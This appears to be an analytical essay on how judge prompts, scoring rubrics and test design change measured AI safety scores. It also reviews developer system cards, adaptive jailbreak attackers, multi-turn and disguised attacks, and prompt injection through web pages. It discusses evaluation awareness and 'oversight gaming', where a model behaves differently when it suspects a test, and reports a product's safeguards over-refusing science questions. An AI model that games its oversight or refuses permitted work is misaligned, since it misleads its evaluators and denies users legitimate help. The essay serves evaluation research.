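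A single scenario is a poor basis for a safety score. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier test of the same scenario, found that superficial changes raised three models' rates of illegal trading from zero to between 70% and 88%. In *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates from about 3–5% to 30–50%, while Mistral's rate fell. Zhou and colleagues' rates were much steadier, with no model's rate changing by more than about 13 percentage points between wordings. They used 370 requests, so those that became safer partly offset those that became more dangerous, which can't happen with a single scenario.

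## The same answers scored by different judges

A tester can also get a different safety score without changing the request or the model's response. Most judges follow their own written prompt, and rewording it can move the compliance rate by 10 or 20 percentage points. Many of the system prompts and examples that researchers use these judges to study have effects of similar size.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

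In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Xinran Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 prompts. Each prompt called for either a claim-by-claim assessment or a single overall one, and either described the judge as a safety expert or gave plain instructions. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

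The table gives the share of responses judged harmful, in per cent. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the final one shows the largest difference between wordings of the same combination.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range | Range from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
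| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average | | | 13.4 | 10.8 |

Rewording alone therefore produced most of the average range. The 10.8 points come from each model's most sensitive combination, and the average over all four combinations is about 9 points. Judging claim by claim or adding the expert persona changed the average rate much less, by two or three points.

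For example, DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% when the prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The third wording gave the highest rates in nearly every case. Zhang suggests that its description of the expert made the judge stricter, but the rates rose just as much in the versions with no expert. The paper prints only the system prompts, so the cause might be a difference in the text it doesn't print.

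Most of the variation came from copyright requests. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points of variation in the six-model average. Larsen also found copyright labels unusually unstable. Scores on a benchmark without these requests would probably depend much less on the judge's prompt.

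The models' ranking changed too. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places between prompts in 83.6% of resampled datasets. At the ends of the ranking, only DeepSeek V3, the least safe model, was stable. MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, the two safest, swapped places in about half of the resamples, although Zhang describes both ends as stable.

The experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate. Zhang also excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that a program couldn't read. The published check on this exclusion gives GLM-5 a range of 6.4 points instead of 18.6, and it seems to come from the paper's second experiment, which used three judge models.

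### Do equivalent instructions give equivalent scores?

Zhang's 12 prompts may not have meant exactly the same thing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had three people confirm that each rewritten safety policy was equivalent to the original, then tested judges on records of AI agents at work. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from repeating the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge they tested, showed no such excess. Verdicts can change in both directions, so the overall rate may move by much less.

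Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one had a far larger effect, changing 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. Judges evidently follow the policy they receive, so small policy differences between prompts could explain some of Zhang's results.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a more reassuring check. A judge scored the same responses under two paraphrased prompts, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. However, the share of responses judged harmful could still differ between the prompts. If one prompt added 0.2 to every score, more responses would cross the threshold for harm even though the correlation would be perfect.

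### Swapping the requests and the scoring rules

Benchmarks differ in their requests as well as their judges, so comparing two published scores can't show which difference matters more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They had 13 open models answer every request from five benchmarks once, then scored the same responses with all five scoring methods, giving 25 combinations of request set and method. Each method included the judge model, its prompt, the rubric and the threshold for calling a response unsafe.

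The unsafe rate typically varied by about 16 percentage points when the scoring method changed and about 10 points when the requests changed (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099). The scoring method mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive because the sample is small (*p* = 0.05).

The methods differed widely on the responses to ForbiddenQuestions requests. That benchmark's own method rated about 97% of them unsafe, because it counted almost any answer as unsafe. StrongREJECT's method rated about 45% of the same responses unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%.

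Methods with strict thresholds and explicit rubrics tended to vary less across sets of requests. JailbreakBench, which requires specific harmful details, had a standard deviation of 0.056. HEx-PHI, which uses a written policy and a five-point scale, had 0.090, and HarmEval, whose criteria cover ethical concerns more broadly, had 0.139. StrongREJECT was an exception, at 0.142, even though it also checks for specific help. JailbreakBench may vary less partly because it rates few answers unsafe, which leaves less room for variation.

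The methods' scores differed most for responses that explained a harmful subject without giving instructions, and for refusals that included an explanation. The broader rubrics sometimes counted such refusals as unsafe. So if a system prompt makes a model explain its refusals more fully, the model's responses could score as more harmful under a broad rubric even if a strict one recorded no harm.

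### SG-Bench's four judges

In a smaller comparison in 2024, Mou and colleagues used four judges to score six models' responses to the jailbreak templates with a task-oriented prompt. The table shows the percentage of responses rated unsafe for three of the models.

| Judge | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.48 | 14.86 | 43.88 |
| GPT-4 | 13.21 | 16.19 | 61.28 |
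| GPT-3.5-turbo | 28.96 | 38.74 | 64.91 |
| Claude 3 | 29.31 | 29.83 | 70.54 |

Changing the judge moved Llama-2-7B's score by 18.8 points, while the role-oriented prompt, SG-Bench's most effective technique, lowered it by 7.7 points. All four judges still ranked the six models in the same order, but the gap between Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from half a point to almost ten points, depending on the judge.

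The judges agreed on the order of the models, but they might disagree about how well the techniques work. Mou and colleagues compared judges in only one prompt condition, so nobody knows whether the role prompt would have shown the same benefit if Claude 3 had scored the answers instead of Llama Guard.

### When a judge's errors cancel

A researcher who tests a technique normally uses the same judge before and after, and it is tempting to assume that its errors cancel. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. As Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the expected score is

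measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both conditions, subtracting one score from the other gives

measured change = (*t* − *f*) × true change.

Any judge that does better than chance then gets the direction of the change right but understates its size. If *t* or *f* differs between the conditions, even the direction can be wrong. The figures in this table are invented percentages.

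| Condition | True harmful rate | Harmful answers flagged (*t*) | Safe answers flagged (*f*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 20 | 90 | 5 | 22.0 |
| Prompt that halves harmful answers | 10 | 90 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Prompt that only adds warnings | 20 | 60 | 5 | 16.0 |
| Prompt that adds visible reasoning | 15 | 90 | 15 | 26.3 |

The second prompt works, and the judge records 8.5 of the 10 points. The third leaves the harmful content unchanged but appears to cut it by 6 points, because the judge mistakes some answers with warnings for safe ones. The last prompt makes the model safer but appears to make it worse, because the judge flags safe answers whose reasoning discusses the harm. (Whether an unsafe trace should itself count as a failure is a separate choice.)

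A judge can have the same overall accuracy in two conditions and still score them differently when they are equally harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are both harmful half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge rates the first as harmful 46% of the time and the second 60%, because it misses more harm in the first and raises more false alarms in the second.

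*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in real data where judges reversed the ranking of two models, though the judges were marking answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges scored it about 12 points lower than Qwen. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

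A judge's error rate can also change when the style of individual answers stays the same. If a prompt stops the most blatant harmful answers but leaves the subtle ones, the judge will miss a larger share of the harmful answers that remain, and the prompt will look more effective than it is.

### Warnings, reasoning and storytelling

To measure how style affects judges, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*Style Over Substance*, 2026) added fixed text to 300 harmful responses without changing the responses themselves. The table shows how often, in per cent, each addition changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe". The first two columns use the same model. The strict prompt told it to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only actionable harm.

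| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, strict prompt | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Claim of an educational purpose | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Refusal before the harmful answer | 19.9 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

Most judges were hardly affected, and the weak ones failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini's ordinary prompt already included instructions to grade content and to count a refusal followed by harmful details as unsafe, but the stricter prompt worked far better. Repeating the judgment didn't help much. With the educational claim, Llama Guard 4 misjudged 11.9% of the harmful responses all three times.

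These results also limit how much of a fall in the measured rate of harmful answers warnings can explain. If 20% of answers are harmful and a disclaimer causes the judge to miss 3% of those, the measured rate falls by only 0.6 percentage points. An opening refusal that causes the judge to miss a fifth of them would lower the rate by 4 points, enough to account for some of the smaller effects of system prompts. But Zhou, Ye and colleagues only added text around existing answers, while a real system prompt can change the whole answer.

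Rewriting the answer had a larger effect in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which used a language model to turn responses into stories. This barely affected human judgments, but the share of harmful responses missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier and by 12 for WildGuard. Reformatting responses as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all the judges. A step-by-step prompt that turns prose into a list could therefore make harm easier to detect without making the model more harmful.

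Disguised requests can also affect judges. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on responses to Chinese requests transformed in 21 ways. Two transformations based on acrostics made all seven judges miss more unsafe responses. No judge had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms.

### Checking a reported change

A credible comparison needs the same judge model version, prompt, rubric and threshold in every condition. Publishing these details lets others repeat the scoring. But the judge can still make different errors in each condition, so people also need to check a sample of responses from each condition.

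With human labels, a researcher can estimate *t* and *f* and correct the score:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For the invented prompt that only adds warnings, this gives (16 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 20%, which is correct. Using the error rates from the condition without a prompt gives (16 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 13%, so the false improvement remains. In Fiedler's biology example, correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the error from about 12 points in the wrong direction to between 22 and 33. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the corrected rate also needs a margin of error that covers both the test responses and the human-checked sample.

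A sample used to test a judge has to include responses that the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that an earlier judge had flagged. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, which shows that false alarms can greatly inflate success rates for attacks. But the sample can't show how much harm the first judge missed. The paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip also applies only to these selected cases, not to ordinary responses.

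Reviewers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which prompt produced the response. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts with those of three people on 300 attempts by two models. The judge matched the majority 90.0% of the time, but the reviewers saw its verdicts, which may have raised agreement. The benchmark also gives only one figure for both models combined. A 10% disagreement rate could hide a difference of several points between the models if most of the errors were on one model's attempts.

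A second judge, preferably from another developer and with a stricter rubric, can show whether the result depends on the first judge's weaknesses. Their compliance rates can differ, but should change in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. If they don't, people should review the responses on which the judges disagree. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace the human check. Rescoring saved responses costs little. Zhou, Ye and colleagues ran their whole experiment, with eight judges, for less than $10 in model fees.

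## What developers test before releasing a model

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a major model, it also publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran beforehand. The refusal tests go well beyond plain requests, mostly by using whole conversations. The main results give much less information about how the model behaves in other languages or with reasoning switched off. Most of these tests also leave out the filters and account checks that both companies add, so the results describe the model more than the product.

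### Which parts of the prompt the tests vary

The table compares two system cards from September 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its refusal tests on Mythos. The first column draws on the refusal and jailbreak sections of OpenAI's card, and the second draws on the executive summary of Anthropic's card.

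| What was varied | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent alone | Fixed jailbreak prompts; requests that combine text and images | Yes, with somewhat more undesirable responses than from recent Claude models |
| Conversations | Difficult conversations based on real use; attackers that adapt to the model's answers | Yes, with results about as good as Mythos 5's |
| System prompt | No comparison with and without one | The claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests |
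| Reasoning | The model reasons before it answers; no comparison with reasoning off | No comparison in the summary |
| Languages | None named | None named in the summary |
| Harmless requests | Fewer refusals and needless caveats than from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Rarely refused |

Reasoning and language both affected refusals in the studies of open models, so a customer who turns reasoning off or works in another language can't assume the published results still hold.

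OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones. This suggests that Astra is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just more cautious.

Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier and smaller model, showed more of the usual trade-off. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In the model's card, Anthropic also reports slightly worse results with harmful system prompts and with prefill, in which someone else writes the first words of the model's answer.

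### The same Claude with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's system prompt comes before every conversation on claude.ai, its own chat service. Other companies that connect to Claude through the API, a programming interface, write their own system prompt or use none. Anthropic found that claude.ai's safety instructions made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. The improvement appeared in both single requests and conversations, and Anthropic later found the same for Mythos 5.1. xAI's model cards, by contrast, give refusal rates only with a policy in place.

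Anthropic states the direction of the effect in these summaries but not its size. The Mythos 5.1 summary also gives no comparison of over-refusal with and without the claude.ai prompt. That comparison would be useful because safety prompts often raise over-refusal, as one did for GPT-5.2.

Anthropic also uses the system prompt to fix weaknesses it finds in testing. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic says updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these problems. A company that builds a counselling app on the API doesn't get that prompt, so it would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

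### Why near-perfect scores led to harder tests

Leading models now pass the older refusal tests almost every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a standard test that sends harmful requests one at a time. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card's appendix, Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of them, compared with about 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

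Although the two scores are close, Mythos Preview failed almost three times as often. Scores this high also leave few failures to study. A model that scores 99.2% on 1,000 requests fails on eight, and a successor that fails on five may have done better only by chance. Small changes to the test can then affect the score as much as changes to the model. Anthropic had added a category on illegal drugs and reorganised three others, which could change the overall average even if the model behaved the same.

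OpenAI responded to the same problem by building Production Benchmarks. These contain conversations that represent difficult cases from real use, chosen because its existing models weren't yet responding ideally. The score is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow, so a safe partial answer can pass. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also warns against comparing scores between system cards, because the policies, graders and test data change.

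In some of the conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals a harmful aim, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. A list of plain requests can't test this. OpenAI ran these cases with and without "safety context", a system that gathers warning signs from a user's other conversations. GPT-6 Astra improved on all of these sets.

Other developers also can't train on private conversations, deliberately or by accident, as they can on AdvBench and other published test prompts. But outsiders can't inspect the conversations, and OpenAI can still train its own models on similar material.

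### A test built from an older model's failures

Choosing cases that existing models handle badly makes it easier for a new model to look better. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on 100 of the same 10,000 requests, with 40 failures in common. On a benchmark built from the first model's 100 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. A benchmark built from the second model's failures would reverse the scores.

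OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had other AI models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. On the cybersecurity jailbreaks, it reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the choice of prompts.

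Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. This tests whether GPT-6 Astra has only learned to recognise GPT-Red's style. GPT-6 Astra would still have an advantage over older models if the second attacker was also aimed at those models.

Newer models can be easier to jailbreak than older ones. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that its two new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. The adjustment will probably make the models refuse some legitimate requests, such as questions from security researchers, unless they also became better at recognising them.

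### Attackers that adapt to the answers

When testers reuse a fixed conversation on a new model, the earlier replies come from somewhere else, often an older model, and the new model might never have written them. Dai and Patel found that earlier turns can make a model more or less compliant, so the test may partly measure how the model continues a conversation containing replies it didn't write.

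In simulated conversations, a second model plays the user. It reads each answer before deciding what to try next, so the conversation depends on how the tested model responds. OpenAI uses adversarial simulated users in its mental health tests. To test for jailbreaks, it uses adaptive attackers developed from its internal attempts to break its models. A grader scores each response by whether it could give meaningful help with something harmful.

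OpenAI scores the jailbreak test by the attacker's budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds on a target only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. If *q*ᵢ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on target *i*, there are *N* targets and the attempts are independent, then the expected score is

*D*(*n*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 − *q*ᵢ)ⁿ.

This is the "at least one failure" count from Zhou and colleagues' rewording study, from the defender's perspective. Here, though, the result includes the number of attempts, so readers are unlikely to mistake the risk from many attempts for the risk from one.

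Two models with the same score after one attempt can score very differently after ten, depending on whether their failures are concentrated on a few targets. Real attackers may do better than the formula implies, because they learn from each failed attempt.

GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test. The attackers were quite different from those used in its training, so the result is better evidence of general resistance than results on the fixed prompts. The result still depends on how good the attackers are, and a skilled person with more time might find an attack they missed.

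Outside tests confirm that conversations can change how often attacks succeed. Cisco, the networking company, attacked commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |

The two models' rates were about half a point apart on single messages, but in conversations GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice Claude's. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have had little reason to prefer either model. Cisco recommends that developers report both kinds of result together, though part of the increase from single messages to conversations may come from giving the attacker more turns.

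Some of the newer tests are already becoming too easy. OpenAI measures whether a user can override instructions from the system prompt or the developer, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. It resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material such as web pages, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has retired two older tests of this kind. At a 99.79% resistance rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

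### When the model recognises a test

Test prompts often look artificial, so a model may recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its refusal rate in testing will overstate its safety in ordinary use. The rate could also understate its safety, because a model might answer a harmful request that it believes is only an exercise.

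A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. OpenAI similarly distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure. A model that notes that a request looks like a test, and then refuses as it would have anyway, is only metagaming. If it refuses only because it expects to be graded, the test no longer measures what it was designed to measure.

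Most of the published figures concern whether models recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview through many simulated scenarios in an automated audit. The model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another outside summary of the card.

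Anthropic attributes that rise in comments about being tested mostly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrases them, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests. The comments may therefore have increased because the model refused more. The clear cases also came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, which would look artificial and deserve a refusal in any case. Comparing refusal rates in responses with and without such comments would therefore exaggerate how much awareness of testing affects refusals.

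A count of comments also misses anything the model recognises but doesn't write down. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked in the model's internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, says Anthropic detected the internal representations of this awareness and then suppressed them to study the effect. Detecting them resembles Cao and colleagues' use of probes to detect harmfulness, and shows only that the information is present in the model. Suppressing them without changing the prompt can provide evidence that they affect the model's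 behavior.

Researchers would need a further comparison to show that awareness of being tested affects refusals. They would send the same harmful requests with the representation intact and with it suppressed, and count the refusals each time. They would also need to suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength, because disturbing a network can weaken its refusals for reasons unrelated to tests. They would include harmless requests too, since awareness might make a model more cautious with everything. A change in some other behaviour, such as deception during a simulated office task, wouldn't show whether awareness affects refusals.

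The 30% rise in comments can't replace that comparison, because it shows only that Mythos Preview mentioned tests more often, not that it would have answered more harmful requests if it had believed they were real. Conversations drawn from real use may reduce the problem because they contain fewer of the features that reveal a test. Simulated users could reintroduce some of those features if they push harder or write more neatly than people do.

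### Safeguards outside the model

Both companies argue that a model's refusals are only one part of a product's safety. OpenAI describes three layers: the model's trained refusals, classifiers that check for harmful use, and later analysis that finds and disrupts abuse. It ran the refusal and jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers, so that they couldn't hide weaknesses in the model's own refusals. Anthropic similarly says that Claude misbehaved in cybersecurity tests run without its production safeguards, which would have added a layer of defence.

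The layers multiply if they fail independently. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the model answers and *m* the share of those answers that the classifier misses. Let *r* be the share of harmless requests that the model refuses and *b* the share of the remainder that the classifier blocks. Then

harmful answers delivered = *a* × *m*

harmless requests lost = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*).

GPT-6 Astra answered 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks. If a classifier missed a tenth of those answers, users would receive answers to 0.85% of the jailbreaks. If the model also refused 2% of harmless requests and the classifier blocked answers to 5% of the rest, 6.9% of harmless requests would go unanswered. The figures for the classifier and for harmless requests are invented. The 0.85% figure is optimistic, because an attack that disguises a request well enough to fool the model may fool the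 classifier too.

Claude Fable 5 shows that a product can refuse more often than tests of the model suggest. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in tests covering its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Fable 5 product refused about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Its safeguards flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through the task. Vals AI, another outside tester, found that the product refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

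These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because its over-refusal tests covered other subjects and the blocking came largely from safeguards added to the product. But a user whose question is blocked loses an answer either way. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic is working to reduce such false alarms but doesn't plan to give up its strict approach. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology and cybersecurity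 safeguards on the public version, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos.

A model's answer can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18. The same request can therefore get different answers from the same model with no visible change to the prompt. This complicates outside testing, because a researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account could be flagged partway through and record more refusals than an ordinary user would see.

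Strong filters are a good reason not to treat a model's compliance rate as the rate at which a product causes harm. They are less reassuring for subjects they don't cover. Fable's additional safeguards concentrate on biology and cybersecurity, so requests for help with harassment or a forged document probably depend more on the model's own refusals and the deployer's system prompt.
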